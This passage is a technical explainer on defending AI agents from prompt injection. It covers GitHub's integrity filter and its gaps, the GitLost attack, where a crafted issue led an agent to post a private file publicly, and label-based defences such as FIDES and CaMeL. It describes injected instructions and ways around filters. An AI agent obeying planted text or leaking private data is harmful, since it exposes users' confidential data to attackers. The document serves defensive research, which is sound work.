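The log is for the maintainers. The agent gets only a shorter list, so it could report that nobody has complained about a crash when a stranger did so yesterday. It might also read a maintainer's "good idea, please do this" without the comment that contained the idea.

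### From author association to integrity level

The gateway bases the level on the author association, on whether the project has merged the item, and on whether the repository is public or private. GitHub currently defines five levels, from highest to lowest:

| Level | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| Merged | Merged pull requests and commits on the default branch, whoever wrote them |
| Approved | Anything by an OWNER, MEMBER or COLLABORATOR, by a bot that GitHub trusts or by a user the project lists as trusted; pull requests in a public repository that don't come from a fork; everything in a private repository |
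| Unapproved | Anything by a CONTRIBUTOR or FIRST_TIME_CONTRIBUTOR |
| None | Anything else, including items by a FIRST_TIMER or an account with no association |
| Blocked | Anything by a user the project has blocked |

A workflow can use any of the first four as its minimum. With a minimum of "approved", the agent receives approved and merged items.

Comments by a MEMBER or COLLABORATOR count as approved even if that person has only read access, so these levels are not the same as permissions. The "unapproved" level includes both past contributors and people who have never contributed to the project.

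GitHub keeps a list of specific bots, such as Dependabot, which proposes software updates, and a project can add others. This is safer than the old rule in Claude Code Action, which admitted any account whose name ended in "[bot]".

### One issue under different rules

Take an account called ravi-s, which once fixed a typo in a public project and so has the association CONTRIBUTOR. It opens an issue, and the project's agent has a minimum of "approved". The gateway works out a base level for the issue, here "unapproved", and applies the first of these rules that fits:

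1. If the project has blocked the author, the level is "blocked".
2. If the issue has a refusal label, the level is "none".
3. If the project lists the author as trusted, the level is the base level or "approved", whichever is higher.
4. If the issue has an approval label, the level is again the higher of the two.
5. Otherwise the base level stands.

Maintainers choose which GitHub labels count as approval or refusal. The issue by ravi-s could then end up in any of these positions:

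| Situation | Level | Does the agent receive the issue? |
|---|---|---|
| No label | Unapproved | No |
| Approval label | Approved | Yes |
| Approval label and refusal label | None | No |
| Approval label, but the project has blocked ravi-s | Blocked | No |

If the project lowered the minimum to "none", the last two rows would have different results, because the agent would receive the refused issue but still nothing written by a blocked user.

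GitHub allows labels on issues and pull requests but not on individual comments. If ravi-s comments on someone else's issue, the comment also starts at "unapproved", and a maintainer can raise it with a reaction instead of a label. This feature is off by default. When it is on, a thumbs-up or heart from an account at "approved" or above raises the comment to "approved", and a thumbs-down or confused face lowers it to "none". If maintainers disagree, the disapproval takes precedence.

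Under GitHub's rules, the gateway checks the level of whoever added a reaction, but for a label it checks only that the label is there. Anyone who can attach labels can therefore give approval, including users with the triage role and any automated job that sorts issues. A project should make sure that an agent reading strangers' text can't attach the approval label itself.

GitHub also attaches the approval label to the issue, not to the version of the text that the maintainer read. As the attacks on edited issues showed, an author can change the text after a maintainer has looked at it, so a careful project would remove the label whenever the issue changes.

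The lists of trusted and blocked users contain logins, not account numbers, so a stranger who registers a trusted contractor's old login gets the contractor's trust level.

### Defaults for public and private repositories

If a public repository sets no minimum, GitHub applies "approved" when the workflow runs. It applies no minimum to private repositories or to internal ones, which a whole company can see, so the agent can read everything its credentials allow.

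Setting a minimum of "approved" on a private repository changes very little, because every item there already counts as approved unless a maintainer has refused it or blocked its author. GitHub's documentation doesn't explain this rule, but the likely reason is that the owner already controls who can post in a private repository.

That reasoning fails when a trusted account posts text that an outsider wrote, because the filter ranks text by who posted it. Some companies have a program that files customers' emails as issues in a private repository. The program has access to the repository, so the filter treats its issues as approved, including the customers' words inside them. The same thing happens on a public project if a maintainer pastes a stranger's message into a comment.

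### A guard that labels and a monitor that compares

GitHub Next built the filter on decentralised information flow control, an established way to track how far software may trust data and where the data may go. Two pieces of software divide the work.

One piece, the guard, contains the rules specific to GitHub. It examines each tool call and the metadata in the reply, then tags every item. A comment by a COLLABORATOR gets an "approved" tag, and a commit on the default branch gets a "merged" tag.

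The other piece, the reference monitor, treats the tags as meaningless strings and only compares sets of them. Each item has a set of secrecy tags, which record where it came from, and a set of integrity tags, which record how far to trust it. The agent has sets of its own, and it may read an item only if both of these hold:

secrecy(item) ⊆ secrecy(agent)

integrity(item) ⊇ minimum integrity(agent)

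The levels are cumulative, so an agent with a minimum of "approved" requires the set {none, unapproved, approved}. The unlabelled issue by ravi-s has only {none, unapproved}, so the monitor removes it. The two rules are reversed for writing.

This division makes the filter easier to extend. To add Jira, another issue tracker, developers would write a new guard that turns Jira's fields into tags, without changing the monitor. The monitor compares tags using ordinary set operations, not a language model, so a comment can't get past it by imitating a maintainer's style.

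However, all the difficult judgements go into the guard's rules. If those rules tagged the wrong accounts as "approved", the monitor would still enforce them exactly. The "[bot]" rule in Claude Code Action was a mistake of this kind.

### What a triage agent can't read

An agent that sorts bug reports has to read reports from strangers, but the default setting on public repositories hides those reports. GitHub had this problem in the repository where it develops Agentic Workflows. According to GitHub's *DIFC Integrity-Filtered Events Report* (2026) for the week to 19 March, the gateway removed items 1,543 times in 52 runs. Two workflows accounted for 80% of the removals. One sorted new issues and the other looked for spam and abuse, so both existed mainly to read what outsiders had posted.

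The number of hidden issues was much smaller than 1,543, because these workflows listed the project's issues 20 to 25 times in a run and the same hidden issues were counted each time. About 95% of the removals fell on a single day, so the total is a poor guide to a normal week.

GitHub's report for 1 April covers 439 removals in 13 runs and shows the filter's practical effect more clearly. Two issues from ordinary users appeared in nearly every run of the sorting agents. The agents could never read them, so the issues stayed in the queue and the agents tried again on the next run. The authors with the most removals were all people, not bots, and the report gives no sign that they had done anything wrong. Neither report counts attacks that the filter stopped, so the two reports document only its drawbacks.

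Lowering the minimum by one level, to "unapproved", would not have helped much. Of the 1,543 items removed in March, 210 were tagged "unapproved" and the other 1,333 were at "none". In April, 97 were "unapproved" and 342 were at "none". The agents would still have missed 86% of the removed items in March and 78% in April.

GitHub's advice here is inconsistent. Its *Example: Automated Repository Maintenance* recommends a sorting agent called Repo Assist that is meant to see all incoming content, but it sets the minimum to "unapproved". That hides every report from people with no association to the project, who may well be ordinary users of the software. The GitHub FAQ instead recommends "none" for sorting or spam detection that needs everyone's content. Records of GitHub's own spam-detection workflow show a run at "none" in which the filter removed nothing.

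At "none", however, the agent again reads text from anyone who wants to manipulate it, so GitHub restricts what such an agent can do. The agent has read-only access and submits proposed changes, which GitHub calls safe outputs, to separate jobs that carry them out. The maintainer lists the permitted kinds of change in advance. Repo Assist can attach labels and post comments, but the software would block it from opening a pull request. Agents that change code keep a minimum of "approved" or "merged". A maintainer can label a stranger's issue to pass it to an agent with a minimum of "approved", but an agent with a minimum of "merged" still won't receive it.

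This arrangement is sensible as long as the maintainers have time to read and label the issues. The April report suggests automatically approving issues that meet certain quality criteria. That would save time, but a stranger can write an issue to meet the criteria, so the project would again be judging text by its wording.

The restrictions on output are optional, too. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) points out that they don't cover workflows whose authors grant write permissions directly or add custom jobs.

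### What gets past the filter

GitHub Next acknowledges that the filter depends on the security of the maintainers' accounts. If an attacker takes over one, everything they post from it still counts as approved, just as GitHub correctly attributed the attackers' commits at Grafana Labs to the company's bot. Once somebody notices the theft, an organisation can add the account to a shared list of blocked users that applies to all its workflows.

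Even the shared list doesn't cover the preparatory steps that workflows often run before the agent starts, such as downloading a list of issues. A separate proxy filters what these steps fetch from GitHub, but it applies only the minimum level and the list of permitted repositories. It does not check for blocked users, trusted users or either kind of label. A preparatory step could therefore download comments from a maintainer's stolen account after the organisation had blocked that account, and if the step saved them to a file, the agent might read them.

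The text that starts a workflow may also reach the agent by another route. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes a step that cleans the title and body of the triggering issue and passes them to the agent. The cleaning includes removing untrusted links and disabling HTML tags, but it doesn't rank the author. A separate check can stop a run from starting based on the role of whoever triggered the workflow. But if a maintainer triggers a workflow on a stranger's issue, the run could pass that check and the stranger's text would still go to the agent.

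GitHub Next also states that the system tracks secrecy but does not enforce it. The guard tags data from a private repository, but the monitor does not yet stop an agent from copying that data somewhere public. GitHub's current reference lists settings for integrity and for which repositories an agent may read, but none for where the agent may send what it has read. Controlling where data goes requires labels that follow the data through to the agent's action.

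### GitLost

In July 2026 the security company Noma Security published an attack in which an agent copied private data into a public comment. Levi's *GitLost* describes a workflow that started when somebody assigned an issue in a public GitHub repository. The agent, which could also read private repositories, read the issue and replied with a comment. Levi wrote an issue that looked like a routine message from a sales executive but also asked about a file in a private repository. The agent fetched the file and posted its contents publicly. GitHub had guardrails against such leaks, but Levi got past them by trying different wordings.

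Noma ran this demonstration in its own repositories, and the private file held only a line or two of test text. The agent treated the body of an issue as a request to fulfil, although anyone can open an issue on a public repository.

*GitLost*, an analysis on MCP Directory, a website about MCP tools, found an integrity filter in the compiled workflow, with a setting for the minimum integrity level. MCP Directory concludes that the filter was active and that the attack got past it. The evidence doesn't establish this, because the workflow filled in the setting's value when it ran, and the analysis gives neither that value nor the author association of the account that opened the issue.

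Several explanations are possible. The minimum may have been "none", so the filter would have removed nothing. Noma may have opened the issue from the account that owned the repository, in which case the issue counted as approved and the filter correctly let it through. Or the issue's text may have reached the agent through the cleaning step instead of the gateway. So GitLost doesn't show that a stranger could have done this to a project with the default minimum of "approved". To find out, someone would have to repeat the test from an unrelated account and publish the minimum they used.

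Developers also disputed whether GitHub was at fault. The workflow's declared permissions covered only its own public repository. The agent could read the private one because Noma had supplied a broader access token, which GitHub's documentation advises against. MCP Directory replies that a demonstration has to create the conditions it is testing, and that some real organisations probably use one such token for everything because it is convenient. Both points are reasonable. GitLost shows what a risky configuration allows, but it doesn't show that the default configuration is vulnerable.

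In *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos*, Levi blames the combination of access to private data, text from strangers and a way to publish. Of these, integrity filtering can remove only the strangers' text. The private file would pass the filter because everything in a private repository counts as approved. Restricting the agent's outputs didn't prevent the leak either, because the leak needed only a comment, which the workflow allowed. Repo Assist is also allowed to post comments.

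The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reported in July that GitHub had not changed its code or added the warning Noma proposed for the documentation. Maintainers can prevent this kind of leak themselves by giving the agent a token for only one repository. They can also list the repositories the agent may read, which by default are all those the token can reach. Either restriction would have stopped the agent from fetching the private file, whoever wrote the issue.

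## How can source labels limit what an agent does after reading?

Filtering doesn't suit an agent whose job is to read strangers' text. Its harness can instead let the text in, keep the source label attached to everything the agent derives from it, and check the label when the agent acts. In GitLost, such a check could have let the agent read and reply to the stranger's issue but stopped it from posting a private file. Like GitHub's filter, the check runs in ordinary software, so the limit doesn't depend on how well a model ranks sources.

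### The lowest label wins

The harness gives every piece of data an integrity level. When the agent combines several inputs, the result takes the lowest level among them:

integrity(result) = min( integrity(input 1), …, integrity(input *n*) )

A summary of a trusted report and a stranger's email is therefore no more trusted than the email. Each action has a minimum level, and the harness runs the action only if:

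integrity(action) ≥ required(action)

An action's inputs include the values the model passes to the tool and everything the model had read when it chose the action. The harness can't detect which text influenced the model, so it treats all of it as an influence, even though the model may have ignored most of it.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies a matching rule to secrecy. If Ana and Ben may read one file, and Ben and Carla may read another, only Ben may read a summary of both. The harness blocks an email if any recipient isn't allowed to read its contents.

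### Two addresses for Alice

Suppose a user asks an email agent to send Alice a contract. Trusted data has level 1, untrusted data has level 0, and the agent can send an email only if the lowest level among the inputs is 1. The user's request, the contract and the user's directory are all at level 1, so if the agent takes Alice's address from the directory, the email goes out.

Now a stranger writes that Alice has a new address. If the agent uses that address, the lowest level is 0, so the harness blocks the email. The stranger may be telling the truth, so the harness can ask the user, whose confirmation would raise the address to level 1.

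Under this rule, the harness can block a correct email. If the agent reads the stranger's message, rightly ignores it and uses the directory's address, the model has still chosen its action after reading text at level 0. FIDES and CaMeL, the two best-developed systems of this kind, reduce the problem by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions.

### FIDES

Costa and colleagues designed FIDES at Microsoft, which has since built it into Agent Framework, its toolkit for developers of agents. In June 2026 this version was still experimental and worked only in Python. Microsoft describes four parts:

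| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| Content labels | Mark each item as trusted or untrusted, and as public, private or "user identity" (the most sensitive, such as passwords) |
| Label tracking | Gives a tool's output the most restrictive labels among its inputs, unless the developer has declared other labels |
| Policy enforcement | Compares the labels of what the agent has read with the limits on a tool, then allows the call, blocks it or asks the user |
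| Separate model | Processes untrusted text without access to any tools |

By default, the harness stores untrusted text under a variable name and shows the main model only the name. If the main model needs a summary, it passes the variable to the separate model. Hidden instructions in the text might cause the separate model to write a command to delete a file, but that model has no tool that could run it. The harness labels the separate model's answer untrusted and stores it under a variable name too.

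In the example with Alice, the main model would receive a variable in place of the stranger's message. It would stay at level 1 and could email Alice at the directory's address. It could also forward the stranger's message to her without reading it, because a FIDES policy can require a trusted recipient while allowing an untrusted message body.

Microsoft's example is an agent that sorts GitHub issues and can read files, edit them and post comments. A stranger's issue contains a hidden request to publish a secret file. The developer has turned off the feature that hides untrusted text from the main model, so the model reads the request and may obey it. The harness has two checks that don't depend on the model noticing the attack. It lets the model read the secret file but labels the contents private, then blocks the comment because the developer has limited comments to public information.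 It would also block an edit to a file, because the editing tool doesn't accept calls from an agent that has read untrusted text.

Sometimes the main model needs information from hidden text to decide what to do. If a user wants the agent to schedule any meeting that an email requests, the next step depends on whether the email contains a request. Costa and colleagues restrict the separate model's answer to yes or no, which is too little to carry a new instruction. A policy can then allow the main model to read the answer. If the answer is yes, the separate model extracts the meeting's details into a variable, which the harness passes to the calendar.

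They tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack settings. With GPT-4o, 152 planted attacks succeeded against a simple agent that had no label checks. With the checks on, none succeeded against either the simple agent or FIDES, once the researchers had reclassified by hand a few cases that AgentDojo's automatic scoring had counted as successes. The checks therefore provided the security, and FIDES's variables mainly helped the agent finish more tasks under them:

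| Tasks completed without an attack | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Simple agent, label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

With checks on, FIDES beat the simple agent by 8 points on average, and by 16 points with OpenAI's o1, which handled variables better. Both models are old now, so a current one might do better.

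The perfect security score is partly due to how the researchers assigned labels. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, so the labels covered every attack in the test. A real developer has to decide which fields to distrust without seeing the attacks first.

### CaMeL

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, from 2025, fixes the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

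1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the plan needs a fact from untrusted text, a quarantined model without tools extracts it.
4. The interpreter stores each value with a record of where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy examines the tool, the values and their records, and allows or denies the call.

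One example plan reads a chat channel, uses the quarantined model to find Bob's email address there, and sends the message "Meeting at 3pm" to that address. An attacker who posts in the channel can't add a step to the plan or change the message, but might get the quarantined model to return a different address. The interpreter records that the address came from the channel, so a policy that requires a trusted recipient blocks the message. The policy also blocks it when the address is correct, even if the user wanted the agent to get the address from the channel.

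*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes this design mathematically. An ordinary agent that reads an email and then calls tools could never use a sending tool that checks labels, because everything the model writes after reading the email inherits the email's label and fails the check. With CaMeL's two models, however, the plan comes from the user's request alone. The paper's theory of information flow supports the conclusion that changes to untrusted data can't influence any value the check accepts as trusted.

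Two research teams have compared CaMeL with their own systems. In *Agent-Sentry*, Sequeira and Iqbal (2026) used tasks from AgentDojo and from AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with more open-ended tasks. CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks but let only 31.0% of legitimate runs through, and it took 26.6 seconds per run, about six times as long as their own system.

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with three models on AgentDojo. Agents completed 35% to 60% of the tasks with CaMeL and 63% to 76% without a defense. The most effective type of attack succeeded 0.3% of the time with Qwen-3.8-27B but 36% with GPT-5.6-Luna. On AgentDyn, none of the three models completed more than 3.75% of the tasks with CaMeL.

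The two teams agree that CaMeL prevents a lot of legitimate work but disagree about how secure it is. Different policies could explain part of the disagreement, since CaMeL enforces whatever policies its operator writes.

CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, extends CaMeL with a check of the whole plan before it runs. For example, a security team might require approval before an agent cuts a computer off from the network. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when it reached that step, perhaps after a long investigation. CaMeLoT detects it in the plan and prompts the privileged model to repair the plan. The check has to simplify loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

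*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (October 2026) extended CaMeL to agents that delegate work to other agents. The extension keeps untrusted data out of the instructions that one agent gives another, but that data can still determine which branch of an existing plan runs. If the plan is to pay a supplier once an email confirms delivery, a false email could trigger the payment.

### Refusals, arguments and permissions

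Labels on whole tool results can be too coarse. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) proposes the Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM), which can label each field separately. In a contact record, ARM might label the name as trusted but not the email address, which an outsider supplied. It also tracks refusals, because an agent that isn't allowed to read a file may still learn from the refusal that the file exists and tell someone. ARM therefore treats the next tool call after a refusal as possibly influenced by it and blocks that call. In a test, ARM blocked all three hand-built attacks, while a deliberately simple comparison system blocked none. The test didn't measure how many legitimate calls ARM would block. Overblocking could be a serious problem, because the published algorithm appears to count each blocked call as a new refusal, which would block the next call too.

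Agent-Sentry has the agent report where each value in a tool call came from. It compares the pattern with earlier runs, checks unclear cases against a list of known values, and asks a model to judge any that remain. Knowing a value's source can help where a list of approved addresses isn't enough, as in one set of tasks where the same colleague is sometimes the recipient the user wants and sometimes the attacker's target. Sequeira and Iqbal report that, on the AgentDojo and AgentDyn runs used to fit its rules, Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3% of attacks and allowed 95.1% of legitimate runs. On runs kept out of the fitting, it blocked 93.2% and allowed 87.1%. The agent's reports are self-asserted, and an attack might corrupt them. The software therefore checks whether a value appears in the source the agent named, which Sequeira and Iqbal say reduces this weakness but doesn't remove it.

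Skills are packages of instructions and code that third parties write for agents. Someone who reviews a skill before installation may rely on its description, which an attacker could have written. Two email skills can have identical code while one description tells the model to use a fixed template and the other tells it to include a password. PACE decides whether to allow each tool call just before it runs, using permissions derived only from the user's authenticated request. Text from a skill, a web page or the model can't add a permission. Across eight benchmarks and three models, PACE had the lowest attack success rate, or tied for it, in 76 of 79 comparisons, and it reduced task completion by at most three points. An attacker that adapted to PACE succeeded in none of 30 cases, compared with 21 without PACE. But the tested version can reinstate a call that one of its checks has blocked,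 so the paper's full mathematical guarantee doesn't cover it. In a smaller study of PACE's components, task completion on AgentDyn fell from 66.7% to 33.3%.

*PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to help choose between the agent's proposed action and an alternative, such as refusing. The network adds a learned source marker to each stretch of text, much as instructional segment embeddings do for each token. If the user asks to pay an invoice to account B, the invoice may supply the amount but may not redirect the payment to account C. On AgentDojo, 0.28% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 85.4% of its tasks under attack, the highest share of the seven defences tested. But Yan and colleagues trained a separate network for each benchmark and tested no attacks adapted to PROVISO. On AgentDojo, outside text also reached the network inside the records of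 the two candidate runs, without its own source marker, so these results are weak evidence about whether the markers helped. PROVISO learns from examples, so it does not offer the kind of guarantee that FIDES and CaMeL aim for.

### Who assigns the labels?

Like GitHub's monitor, these systems enforce labels even when the labels are wrong. Chinaei acknowledges that labeling individual fields adds nothing if the developer gives every field the label of the whole record. When Li and colleagues tested FIDES on WASP, a benchmark for web agents, between 24% and 40% of attacks succeeded, compared with 5% to 19% against undefended agents. A label check shouldn't make an agent easier to attack, so the labels or policies may have been poorly suited to web browsing.

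By default, Microsoft's harness treats a tool's output as untrusted and public if the developer hasn't labelled it. Treating the output as untrusted is cautious, but treating it as public means that if an unlabelled tool reads private files, the secrecy check won't stop the agent from publishing them. Developers can change this default. They can also run FIDES in a mode that blocks nothing to see how the labels spread before they turn on enforcement.

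Costa and colleagues suggest that developers could base some labels on attested metadata, such as a sender's address that has passed DMARC. The harness would still need its own list of suppliers' domains to catch a lookalike such as northgate-billing.example.

Developers also need a safe way to raise a label, for instance after a separate program has checked an address. In a proposal for future work, Chinaei suggests that permission to do this should cover one value or transformation and leave a record, and that the agent's model shouldn't do the checking. Testing a whole system like this is also hard, and none of the 26 benchmarks and datasets in the survey by Wang and colleagues evaluates the complete chain of provenance.

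### One message can taint a whole session

When labels spread too far, they can stop an agent from completing ordinary tasks. With no attack under way, the simple agent completed 93.3% of AgentDojo's Slack tasks without checks and 20.0% with them. Microsoft lists this spread among FIDES's limitations. Once an untrusted issue enters the main model's context, the rest of the run is untrusted unless the developer deliberately removes the issue.

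Keeping the text in a variable is the main published remedy, and it raised the Slack figure to 47.6%. It requires an extra model call, and the main model has to work from names and short answers instead of the text. Microsoft is considering labels that apply to single messages or fade as the harness shortens the conversation. Costa and colleagues also cite a method that identifies which messages influenced an answer and regenerates it from those alone. The new answer can have a higher label if none of those messages was untrusted.

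Yes-or-no answers limit what an attacker can pass to the main model, but a stranger's email can still produce a false yes. Several answers together can also carry more information, since ten of them can distinguish 1,024 possibilities. FIDES records the type of each answer in its label, so a policy can accept a yes or no for a calendar entry but require trusted data for a payment.

### When the instructions are in the file

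Some users want the agent to act on outside text. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, a user may ask the agent to read a file and pay the bill described in it. Reading the file makes the agent's context untrusted, so FIDES blocks the payment. About 44% of the banking tasks similarly depend on what the agent reads. Costa and colleagues argue that most of these failures are intended. Their argument is reasonable, because an attacker who can edit the file can change the account number.

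Sequeira and Iqbal argue that such benchmarks exaggerate the problem. They expect a real user to state at least one sensitive detail, such as the account number, and leave only the rest to the file. That is plausible for a large payment. But a language model wrote the prompts in their own larger dataset, so the dataset can't show how people phrase requests.

*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) offers a compromise in which outside text may fill in the details of an authorised task but can't authorise anything new. If a user asks the agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice, a search result may supply the file's identifier. If the result also contains an instruction to send a copy to someone else, the software rejects that email because the user never authorised the recipient. The software also records that the recipient's address came from outside text, so the address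 doesn't gain authority by appearing again in a later tool result.

The researchers tested this system, called SARA, on AgentDojo and AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. It cut attack success from between 16% and 33% to at most 0.63%, and agents under attack completed at least as many tasks with SARA as without it. However, SARA can misinterpret what the user's request covers, and it is not designed to protect a user who tells the agent to do whatever a file says.

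A forged invoice remains difficult for all these systems. The user has authorised a payment, and the agent needs an account number to make it. Sequeira and Iqbal say that their model judge won't reliably catch a fake that looks just like a real invoice. The label correctly shows that the number came from outside, but a genuine invoice would get the same label. To tell them apart, the harness needs to compare the number with one it already had for the supplier, or ask the user.
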